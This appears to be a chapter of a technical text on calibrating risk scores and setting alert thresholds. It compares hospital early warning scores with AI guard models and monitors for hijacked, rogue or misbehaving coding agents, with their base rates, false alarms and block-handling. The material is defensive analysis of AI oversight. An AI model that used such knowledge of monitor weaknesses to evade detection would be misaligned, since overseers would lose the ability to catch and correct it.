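Comparing different harms requires a probability for each. Suppose one action has a 2% chance of destroying backups worth $1 million, and another has a 40% chance of publishing a draft too early, which would cost $1,000. The expected losses are $20,000 and $400, so the risk to the backups deserves attention first. If the true chance of destroying the backups is 0.02%, that expected loss falls to $200 and the order reverses.

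Severity matters as much as probability in this calculation, but some filters leave it out. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, says that the service blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not the severity of the harm. In the guide's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second more severe. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* give each kind of harm separate scores for probability and severity.

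A designer who combines filters also needs their scores to mean the same thing. *FinHarness* takes the higher of its two risk scores, which works only if 0.5 represents the same danger on both scales. Otherwise, the filter that overstates risk will set off most of the alarms.

Probabilities also help a team plan its reviews, because adding up well-calibrated risks gives the expected number of true events. In the example above, a team that relied on filter B would expect 54 cases of misbehavior among the 100 highest-risk sessions but find 14. A provider might also want more certainty before taking some actions than others. OpenAI suggests using moderation results to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with an account, and a mistaken suspension harms a user much more than a short delay.

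### From points to risk

The simplest way to turn points into risk is to look up how often the outcome occurred at each total. This works well for common totals but is unreliable for rare ones. For example, if 9 of 30 sessions with a total of 6 involved misbehavior, the observed risk is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. A total of 6 could even look safer than a total of 5 by chance.

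A logistic curve makes better use of scarce data:

$$\log(\text{odds}) = a + b \times \text{total}.$$

A logistic regression on the total score has only two numbers to estimate, and sessions at every total help estimate them. But the designer has to assume that each extra point multiplies the odds by the same amount.

Suppose the developers of the invented agent score fit this curve to past sessions and get *a* = −6 and *b* = 1. A total of 4 then gives log odds of −2, odds of 0.135, and a risk of 0.135/1.135, or 11.9%. Reviewers later read 10,000 new sessions for the developers, none scoring above 6.

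| Total (invented example) | Sessions | Stated risk | Misbehavior expected | Misbehavior found | Observed risk | Risk from a new curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 0.25% | 17.3 | 21 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.67% | 10.7 | 12 | 0.75% | 0.68% |
| 2 | 800 | 1.8% | 14.4 | 12 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 4.7% | 19.0 | 12 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 120 | 11.9% | 14.3 | 9 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
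| 5 | 50 | 26.9% | 13.4 | 7 | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 30 | 50.0% | 15.0 | 9 | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| **All** | **10,000** | | **104.1** | **82** | | |

The old curve overstates the risk most among the 200 sessions that reached the threshold of 4. It implies about 43 cases of misbehavior there, but the reviewers found 25. The last column comes from a new curve fitted to these sessions, with *a* = −5.79 and *b* = 0.81. Statisticians call this recalibration, and it changes neither the points nor the AUROC. The developers still need to test the new curve on other sessions, because it is likely to fit the ones they used to estimate it.

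### Measuring calibration

A calibration plot puts the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. For the old curve, the points would start just above the diagonal and fall well below it at high totals. The plot is the most informative check, but it needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without, and the agent example has only 82 cases with the outcome.

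The calibration intercept, one of two numbers that summarize the plot, is the amount to add to every stated log odds so that the expected number of events matches the observed number. It should be 0. A negative value means the score overstates risk. Here it is −0.27, which multiplies the odds by 0.76. Errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for one group and too low for another, don't show up in the intercept.

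The calibration slope shows whether the stated risks are too spread out. It comes from a regression of the outcomes on the stated log odds, and it should be 1. The slope in the example is 0.81, so the high risks are too high and the low risks too low compared with the average. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee good calibration, because the curve can bend away from the diagonal in the middle.

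The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true event and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model that assigns every case the base rate $\bar{y}$ scores $\bar{y}-\bar{y}^2$. In the agent example, that is 0.0081, compared with 0.0079 for the old curve and 0.0077 for the new one. The old curve was 20 percentage points too high at a total of 6, yet correcting the whole curve improves the Brier score by only 0.0002.

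Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* why a low Brier score doesn't show good calibration. The score depends heavily on how uncertain the outcomes are. In simulations, a model of osteoporosis that overstated nearly every risk by 10 percentage points had a Brier score of 0.064, while a model of smoking that stated every risk correctly had a worse score, 0.168, because smoking was more common and harder to predict. A prediction that a safety team would dislike can also get a better Brier score. If an event has a 10% chance, a prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.1000, better than the 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%.

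Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure in machine learning. It sorts cases into bins by stated risk and averages the gap between stated and observed risk:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{stated risk}_b - \text{observed frequency}_b\right|.$$

With one bin for each total, the old curve has an ECE of only 0.0032, because the thousands of quiet sessions outweigh the few dangerous ones. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *ProbGuard* (2026), a filter trained to estimate the risk of an unsafe reply from its opening words, uses ten bins of equal width. In the agent example, these would put totals 0 to 3 in one bin and lower the ECE to 0.0022, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Developers of a filter for rare events should therefore also report the gap between predicted and observed risk among cases near and above the threshold.

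Medical studies often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which groups cases by stated risk and tests whether the gaps between stated risks and observed rates are larger than chance would explain. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing a score on new data, advises against it. The grouping is arbitrary, and the result doesn't give the size or direction of the error. The result also depends on the amount of data. A test of this kind on the seven totals in the agent example gives a *P* value of about 0.03, which most researchers would take as evidence of poor calibration. With a tenth as many sessions in the same proportions, the *P* value would be about 0.98, although the stated risks would be just as wrong.

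*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports a Hosmer-Lemeshow test as well as a calibration intercept and slope. The score estimates the chance that someone whose heart has stopped outside a hospital will regain a pulse. In this Taiwanese city, the test gave a *P* value below 0.001, which indicated that the predictions were miscalibrated but not in what way. The calibration intercept was +0.71, so the actual odds of regaining a pulse were about twice what the score predicted. The slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1. The hospitals could therefore keep the points but would need a new conversion from points to risk.

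### Five scores in patients aged 80 or over

*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) examined both discrimination and calibration, using the records of 50,645 patients who came to one hospital in Rome between 2015 and 2024. The outcome was death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival, which occurred in 1,233 patients (2.4%). The study excluded injured patients and those who died or went to intensive care within the first hour, since their danger was clear without a score.

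NEWS had the highest AUROC, at 0.782, and MEWS the lowest, at 0.747. The Brier scores ranged from 0.0220 for the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS), a point score that includes age, to 0.0229 for NEWS2. A model that gave every patient the average risk would have had a Brier score of 0.0238, so the five scores reduced the error by only 4% to 8%.

The scores can still be useful. Hoessly points out that when an outcome is rare, even correct risks can have a Brier score close to that of predicting the average risk for every patient. A patient who deteriorated had a higher NEWS total than one who didn't about 78% of the time. But the scores rarely justified telling a doctor that a particular patient was likely to deteriorate within a day. With the threshold set so that at least a tenth of flagged patients deteriorated, NEWS caught 41.5% of those who did, and nine in ten alerts were false.

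Covino and colleagues call REMS the best calibrated of the five, partly because it had the lowest Brier score. This is weak evidence because the Brier score also depends on discrimination, and REMS may have scored low because it picked out a small group at high risk. At its own threshold for the same minimum of one in ten, 15.2% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, compared with 10.1% for NEWS. REMS did have a slope of 0.997, compared with 0.950 for NEWS. However, the researchers seem to have fitted the risk curves to the same Rome patients, in which case good calibration is unsurprising. Another hospital couldn't assume that the same totals carried the same risks.

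### Adding age and sex to NEWS

The Rome study also tested the International Early Warning Score (IEWS), which accounts for age and sex. Its AUROC in these very old patients was 0.779, no better than that of NEWS. The way researchers built the score explains why.

*Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* (Candel, Nissen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a calibration problem. NEWS gives a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same vital signs the same total, although the older patient is much more likely to die. The researchers kept the NEWS bands and added age and sex. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 95,553 emergency patients at three Dutch hospitals to predict death in the hospital, then rounded the coefficients to whole points. Age adds nothing up to 40, 4 points from 66 to 75, and 7 points from 91 to 100.

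They then tested the score on 14,809 patients at two Danish hospitals. A positive intercept means that the score understates risk.

| Age of Danish patients | Intercept, NEWS | Intercept, IEWS | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, IEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–65 | −1.05 | −0.52 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 66–80 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Over 80 | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All ages | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

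The overall intercept for NEWS is only 0.20 because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The odds of death were about 2.6 times what NEWS implied for patients over 80, and about a third of what it implied for those under 66. The IEWS made these errors much smaller. It also raised the overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87, partly because age helps to rank older patients above younger ones. That advantage largely disappears when all the patients are old. Among Danish patients over 80, the IEWS ranked them no better than NEWS did, just as in Rome.

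One weakness of the study is that about 90% of the Dutch records were missing the patient's level of consciousness, so the researchers had to estimate it from other information. The Danish records were far more complete, so the Danish results are more reassuring.

A score with new points also needs new thresholds. The median IEWS total in Rome was 8, so a hospital that kept the NEWS threshold of 5 would call a doctor to most patients over 80. An AI developer could face the same problem with different kinds of agent. If coding agents routinely open credential files and customer-service agents almost never do, the same total will correspond to different risks in the two groups. The developer could fit a separate curve for each group, or include the type of agent in the score.

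### Guard models that are too confident

Many AI filters use a trained classifier's output as one of their signals. Guard models, for example, are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, usually with a probability. Studies from 2026 found that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so they may be no more accurate as statements of risk than a sum of hand-set points.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models were fairly small, open models, well behind the best current ones. All six were overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their stated confidence implied. Their ECEs ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. (In this version of the measure, the bins compare a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the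 verdict is right.)

Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which divides every log odds by one number, *T*, estimated from labeled cases. This reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A stated risk of 99%, which has log odds of 4.6, becomes 85% with the smallest *T* that Hu needed (2.7) and 62% with the largest (9.0).

Temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged, and a risk of 50% stays at 50%, so it doesn't correct any wrong verdicts. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after scaling. The corrected risks also apply only to data in which half the items are harmful, so a developer would need to adjust them again for the base rate in real traffic.

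A filter can also have a low ECE and still perform poorly. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu calculated what would happen if people reviewed the half of the items each model was least confident about. OLMo would still get 24.7% of the remaining items wrong, while Gemma-2-9B, which had a worse ECE of 0.168, would get only 8.4% wrong. Gemma made fewer mistakes to begin with, and its confidence was also better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

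The dedicated guard models were better calibrated. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, their average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, though two of them missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

Even guard models that rank text very well can produce poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked text best, with an average AUPRC of 94.1 out of 100, against 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. AUPRC summarizes positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. But Qwen3Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.138, while LLaDA-Guard's was 0.088, the lowest of all.

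LLaDA-Guard works rather like Turing's method for weighing evidence. It estimates how probable a text's words would be if the text were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. To turn this comparison into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is unlikely in real traffic. Calibration also varied greatly between datasets, with an expected calibration error of 0.019 on one and 0.160 on another, so developers need to check the model on their own data rather than rely on a published average.

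### Scores stuck at zero or one

Temperature scaling can't help when a model gives almost every case one of two scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on text or images, scored 99.8% of cases at zero or one.

This hardly matters if the developer accepts the model's verdicts as they are. The reasoning model's F1 on harmful replies was 76.6 out of 100, close to the 77.3 of ResponseGuard, Na's own model, which doesn't write out any reasoning. The problem appears when a provider wants fewer false alarms. With at most 1% of harmless cases flagged, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity, because many harmless and harmful cases shared the top score and no threshold can separate tied cases.

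ResponseGuard's scores were more spread out. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it left the half of cases it was least confident about for someone else to decide. Na had an obvious interest in showing the advantages of this design and tested only one reasoning model, so others may behave differently.

A point score can still use a guard model whose scores are almost always near zero or one, if the designer treats its output as a yes-or-no signal and ignores the exact probability. If the model flags 80% of harmful cases and 8% of harmless ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10, even if the model outputs a probability of 99.99%. Using that probability directly would imply odds of 9,999 to 1, and this signal's points would outweigh all the others.

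## Thresholds, rare events and the number of alerts

If only one session in 10,000 involves misbehavior, a session that shows a signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 is still almost certainly harmless. The same can be true of a session flagged by the full score, so a threshold that looks good in a test can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle in real use.

### From test results to real traffic

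Suppose a share π of all cases are true events. A score with sensitivity *Se* and false-positive rate *FPR* correctly flags π × *Se* of all cases and wrongly flags (1 − π) × *FPR*. Its positive predictive value is therefore

$$PPV = \frac{\pi \times Se}{\pi \times Se + (1-\pi) \times FPR}.$$

The table applies the sensitivity (90.8%) and false-positive rate (1.2%) of Corll's filter to a million conversations. The base rate in the top row comes from Corll's data, and the other three are assumptions.

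| Base rate | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (test set) | 50,122 | 5,069 | 11,357 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,082 | 918 | 11,900 | 43.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 92 | 12,009 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 9 | 12,019 | 0.75% |

As attacks become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row. At one attack in 1,000 conversations, catching every attack would raise the positive predictive value only from 7.0% to 7.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 13.1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the alerts to be correct.

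*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) looks for this problem in eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. Where a test set contained both harmless cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also trains its own detectors, including a logistic regression on which tools an agent used and how, with an AUROC of 0.879. About half of the test sessions for this detector were attacks, and about 80% of its flags were correct at the chosen threshold. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold, and reviewers would get 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions.

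Positive predictive value also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its positive predictive value would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

Another of their detectors flagged none of the 825 harmless test sessions, but a detector with a false-positive rate as high as about 0.4% could also produce no false alarms in a sample that small. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, the positive predictive value could be as low as about 15%. Developers who expect attacks to be rare therefore need to test a filter on a very large number of harmless cases.

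### How rare are the events?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives base rates for a different kind of event. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These users are in distress and aren't misusing the service, so the figures don't measure the rate of attacks. But they show that an event can be well below one in 1,000 on a large service, and that it is rarer per message than per user. If a detector were as accurate as Corll's filter, about 10% of its alerts would be correct at a base rate of 0.15%, and under 4% at 0.05%.

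The closest figure to a published rate of misbehavior comes from OpenAI's monitor on its own coding agents. The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions, and many of them came from deliberate tests.

Researchers who do correct for the base rate tend to assume a much higher one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict an AI's unethical action before it happens, uses 8%. This is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper treats as the closest proxy for how often models misbehave. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its alerts are correct. None of the models it tested met both criteria. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor with a sensitivity of 75% could meet the standard with a false-positive rate of 2.8%, but if one case in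 1,000 were unethical, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.03%.

*StepShield* (2026) reports a positive predictive value of 60% for a language model that judges agents' runs. This figure assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue. It calls that base rate realistic, but 8.1% is just the share of rogue runs in its test set. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, 1.7% of the same judge's alerts would be correct. A pattern-based filter in the same test caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Its positive predictive value was 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

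Measuring a low base rate is difficult in itself, because the usual tool is another imperfect detector. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, Corll's filter would flag 1.29% of conversations, 13 times the true rate. A team that knows the filter's accuracy can correct for this:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - FPR}{Se - FPR}.$$

However, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 1.1% instead of 1.2%, the same 1.29% would imply a base rate of 0.21%, about twice as high. OpenAI likewise warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly. Human review of a random sample avoids the problem, but it is slow when attacks are rare.

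### Correcting a stated risk

A score that states a risk needs the same adjustment when the base rate changes. The evidence in a case multiplies its odds, and that multiplier stays the same, so only the starting odds need replacing:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Many guard models are trained on data in which half the items are harmful, or give risk estimates that apply to such data. The table adjusts these estimates for lower base rates.

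| Stated risk when half the items are harmful | When 10% are | When 1% are | When 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

For a point score with a logistic curve, the correction changes only the constant *a*. In the invented agent score, 0.82% of sessions involved misbehavior, and a total of 6 meant a 28% risk on the refitted curve. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, *a* would drop from −5.79 to −7.90, and the risk at a total of 6 would fall to 4.5%.

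This works only if true events and harmless cases each look the way they did before. If attackers change their methods, or a new product brings in many more of the hard harmless cases that Abbasi and colleagues tested, the multipliers change and the developer has to estimate them again.

### One reading or a whole stay

Hospital staff score the same patient many times, and each reading can trigger an alert. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* reports a NEWS total of 5 or more in 6.0% of readings but in 31.8% of hospital stays. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published counts.

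| NEWS of 5 or more | One reading | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 6.0% | 31.8% |
| Base rate of deterioration | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Sensitivity | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| False-positive rate | 5.5% | 29.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 9.5% | 12.2% |

Nearly three in ten patients who never deteriorated set off an alert at some point during their stay, which is more than a hospital manager might expect from the left-hand column alone. The positive predictive value is still slightly higher per stay than per reading, but only because deterioration is about four times as common per stay.

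If each case has a chance *f* of an alert, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one alert in *n* cases is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

The median stay lasted 96 hours, or 24 readings at one every four hours. If each reading independently had a 6% chance of producing an alert, 77% of such stays would have at least one. The real figure is much lower because alerts cluster in the same patients. A very sick patient can score 5 or more at many consecutive readings, while most patients never reach 5.

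Agents can take far more than 24 actions in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's filter for coding agents blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be 33% in a harmless session of 100 actions and 87% in one of 500. If errors clustered, these chances would be lower, but the average would still be two false blocks per 500 actions.

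Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block. By the formula, a session would need only 26 actions to reach 10%. The comparison is rough, since Gusto's engineers may do different work from Anthropic's and some of the blocks were presumably correct.

Anthropic deals with the accumulation of false alarms mainly by limiting the disruption from each one. A blocked agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task, and the system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false blocks in a row would be one in 16 million. They probably aren't independent, because a legitimate task that keeps needing the same unusual command may trigger the same mistake every time.

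### From costs to a threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of flagging a true event and *C* the cost of flagging a harmless case. Flagging a case with risk *p* is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal at the threshold risk

$$p_t = \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If catching one case of misbehavior is worth 19 false alarms, the threshold risk is 1/20, or 5%. On the refitted curve for the invented agent score, a total of 3 means a risk of 3.3% and a total of 4 means 7.2%, so the existing threshold of 4 is right. If catching one case is worth 49 false alarms instead, the threshold risk is 2% and the filter should start flagging at 3. If misbehavior becomes as rare as one session in 1,000, the risk is below 5% even at a total of 6, so if a catch is still worth 19 false alarms, the threshold should rise to 7, though the points can stay the same.

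One system can also need several thresholds, because the harm done by a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's filter for coding agents has two stages. The first is quick, flagging 8.5% of harmless actions and missing 6.6% of dangerous ones. That rate of false alarms is acceptable because a flag only triggers a slower check by a model that reasons about the action. The slower check reduces false blocks to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rises to the 17% reported earlier.

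How much false alarms matter also depends on the alternative to the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic started with a very broad biology filter for its Claude Fable 5 model. This allowed the company to release the model before finishing its research on a more precise filter, but it caused many false alarms. Turning away some legitimate biologists seems a fairly minor drawback compared with not releasing the model at all.

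People will often disagree about *B* and *C*. *C* may also change, since staff who get too many false alarms may stop responding to the real ones. A team with a fixed number of reviewers may set the threshold so that alerts fill the reviewers' day, but working out the trade-off that threshold implies is still useful.

### Comparing thresholds by net benefit

Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit to compare thresholds when the costs are uncertain. It counts the true events flagged and subtracts the false alarms, after converting the false alarms into the same unit:

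$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

At a threshold risk of 5%, for instance, each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a catch.

In the Yale New Haven counts, 46 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved deterioration. A NEWS threshold of 5 flagged 38.7 of these and 279.0 stays without deterioration, while a threshold of 7 flagged 31.0 with deterioration and 110.9 without. Any useful threshold should do better than flagging every patient or flagging nobody.

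| Threshold risk | False alarms worth one catch | Flag all | NEWS 5 or more | NEWS 7 or more | Flag none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | **36.4** | 35.9 | 29.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 26.5 | **33.0** | 28.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | −4.2 | 24.0 | **25.1** | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −60.0 | 7.7 | **18.6** | 0 |
| 25% | 3 | −272.0 | −54.3 | −6.0 | **0** |

The entries are net benefit per 1,000 stays, with the best policy in bold. A value of 25.1 means the policy is as good as catching 25.1 deteriorating patients with no false alarms. A graph of these values against the threshold risk is called a decision curve. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed patients can still agree on a policy if it is best at every threshold they consider reasonable.

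Here, lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches 2,817 more deteriorating patients and adds 60,993 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra patient caught. A hospital should prefer 5 if it would accept more false alarms than that to catch one more patient. NEWS uses both thresholds, which makes sense because the response at 5, a visit from a ward doctor, takes fewer resources than the response at 7, an emergency call to a critical care team.

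The calculation counts a stay with ten alerts the same as a stay with one, and a warning an hour before a cardiac arrest the same as a warning a day before, although these differences matter on a ward. It also assumes that someone acts usefully on each correct alert.

Measured by net benefit, a filter that either blocks or allows is better than allowing everything only if its positive predictive value is higher than the threshold risk. At one attack in 1,000 conversations, Corll's filter meets this condition if stopping an attack is worth more than about 13 wrongly blocked conversations. At one in 10,000, stopping an attack must be worth more than about 132.

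### What maximizing F1 assumes

Corll instead chose the filter's persistence factor by looking for the highest F1, which can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{\text{cases flagged} + \text{true events}}.$$

Flagging one more case with risk *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1, on average, and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. Maximizing F1 therefore means flagging every case with a risk above half the best F1 the filter can reach. If that F1 is 86%, the threshold is a risk of 43%, at which one caught attack counts as much as about 1.3 false alarms. Nobody chose that ratio, and it would change if the filter or the test set changed.

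Corll reports that F1 peaked at 85.9% with a persistence factor of 0.45, although the rates given for a factor of 0.6 imply an F1 of 86.5%. Moving from 0.45 to 0.6 would catch about 30 more attacks in the test collection and block about 31 more harmless conversations, which seems a good trade there. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would block about 60 more harmless conversations for each extra attack caught.

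### One score for several levels of strictness

Platforms also differ in what they consider harmful. Some allow sexual content with a label, for example, and others ban it. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model for this situation. It gives each user prompt or model reply a risk category and a score from 0 to 100, and each platform applies its own threshold to the score.

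FlexGuard was trained on scores from a larger language model, which rated existing examples using a written rubric that divides the scale into five severity levels, each 20 points wide. The scores of examples already labeled safe were then squeezed into the range from 0 to 40, and those of unsafe examples into 40 to 100. FlexGuard learned to reproduce these adjusted scores, first by imitation and then through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer its score was to the target.

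The test set has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies. Half of each are benign, and the rest are spread evenly over four levels from low to extreme. Under the strict standard, all four levels are unsafe. Under the moderate standard, only the top three are, and under the loose standard, only the top two. The matching thresholds from the rubric are 20, 40 and 60. Ding and colleagues also tried thresholds that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of labeled examples.

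| F1 on prompts (%) | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, thresholds from the rubric | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Doubao-1.8, told which standard to apply | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

The rubric's thresholds did nearly as well as the tuned ones, which is useful for a platform with no labeled data of its own. On replies, FlexGuard averaged 80.3 with tuned thresholds, against 77.4 for GPT-5, the best of the other models. Ding and colleagues describe this lead as 9.64%, but their averages give 3.7%. The lead may also be somewhat inflated, because the human annotators checked labels that a language model had proposed using the same rubric.

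Much of the fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 from the strict to the loose standard could come from the change in base rate. Unsafe items make up 50% of the test set under the strict standard but only 25% under the loose one. Ding and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that the filter can't adapt, but the change in base rate alone would lower F1 from 82.9 to 69.4 for a filter that always caught 85% of unsafe items and flagged 20% of safe ones.

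The bottom row of the table shows the F1 scores for flagging everything, which follow from the mix of test cases. Two other models got the same scores when their thresholds were tuned for F1. LlamaGuard3 scored 66.67 under the strict standard on both prompts and replies, and WildGuard scored 54.55 on replies under the moderate standard. The tuning probably chose thresholds low enough to flag everything. WildGuard had scored 77.54 on the same replies with its ordinary yes-or-no verdicts. Flagging everything can look tolerable on a test set with so many unsafe items, but it would block every user on a real platform.

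FlexGuard's thresholds also differ from a threshold risk, because its score measures the severity of content rather than the chance of harm. Moving the threshold from 40 to 60 changes which content the platform forbids, but not how sure the platform must be before it acts, which is what a threshold risk sets. A platform that has chosen the loose standard still has to decide how many harmless posts it is willing to block for each extreme one it catches.

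## Testing a score on data from elsewhere

The sensitivity and false-positive rate used to choose a threshold are measured on a particular set of cases. The score can do much worse on other cases, and developers often learn this only when someone outside the team tests it. Medical researchers have run many such tests, while developers of AI filters have run only a few, but some of the same problems have already turned up.

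### From the same cases to different ones

Tests differ in how far the test cases are from the ones the developers used to build the score.

| Type of test | Hospital example | AI filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent performance | The patients used to build the score | The sessions used to build the score |
| Internal validation | Other patients from the same records | Other sessions from the same logs |
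| External validation, later time | Next year's patients at the same hospital | Sessions after the agent gets a new model |
| External validation, other site | Patients in another country | Another company's agents |
| External validation, other kind of case | Emergency patients instead of ward patients | Customer-service agents instead of coding agents |

Apparent performance usually overstates how well a score will work on new patients, because a score fitted to data also fits the chance patterns in that data. If several of the patients who died happened to have a slightly low temperature, a regression will give low temperature too many points. Those points will look justified while researchers test the score on the same patients.

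Internal validation estimates how large this exaggeration is. The simplest method is to set some cases aside at random, but this leaves fewer cases for building the score. Bootstrapping uses them all. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.85 on the data used to build it. The researchers draw a new sample of the same size from those records, allowing repeats, and rebuild the score from scratch on that sample. They test the rebuilt score on both the sample and the original records, and repeat the whole process several hundred times. If the AUROC averages 0.86 on the samples and 0.82 on the original records, fitting adds about 0.04, and a fairer figure for the original score is 0.81.

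Gerry and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, or splitting the data by date or hospital when the dataset is very large. In their review, 19 early warning scores were internally validated, 13 by splitting the data and only two by bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping doesn't work well for hand-weighted scores, because a computer can't repeat a committee's judgment hundreds of times. If the committee never looked at the data, there is no overfitting to correct. But designers usually try several sets of points and keep the best, which also fits the score to the data. Suppose a designer tries 20 sets that each really catch 70% of attacks, and tests each on 50 attacks. If the results were independent, the best set would appear to catch about 82%. The exaggeration is smaller, but still present, when all 20 sets are tested on the same 50 attacks, because they will mostly catch and miss the same ones. Designers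 can avoid it by setting aside some cases for testing before anyone starts choosing points.

Even a perfect internal validation only tests a score on cases collected and labeled in the same way as those used to build it. Only an external test can show how the score performs at a hospital that measures breathing rates carelessly, or at a company whose agents routinely open credential files.

### Leakage

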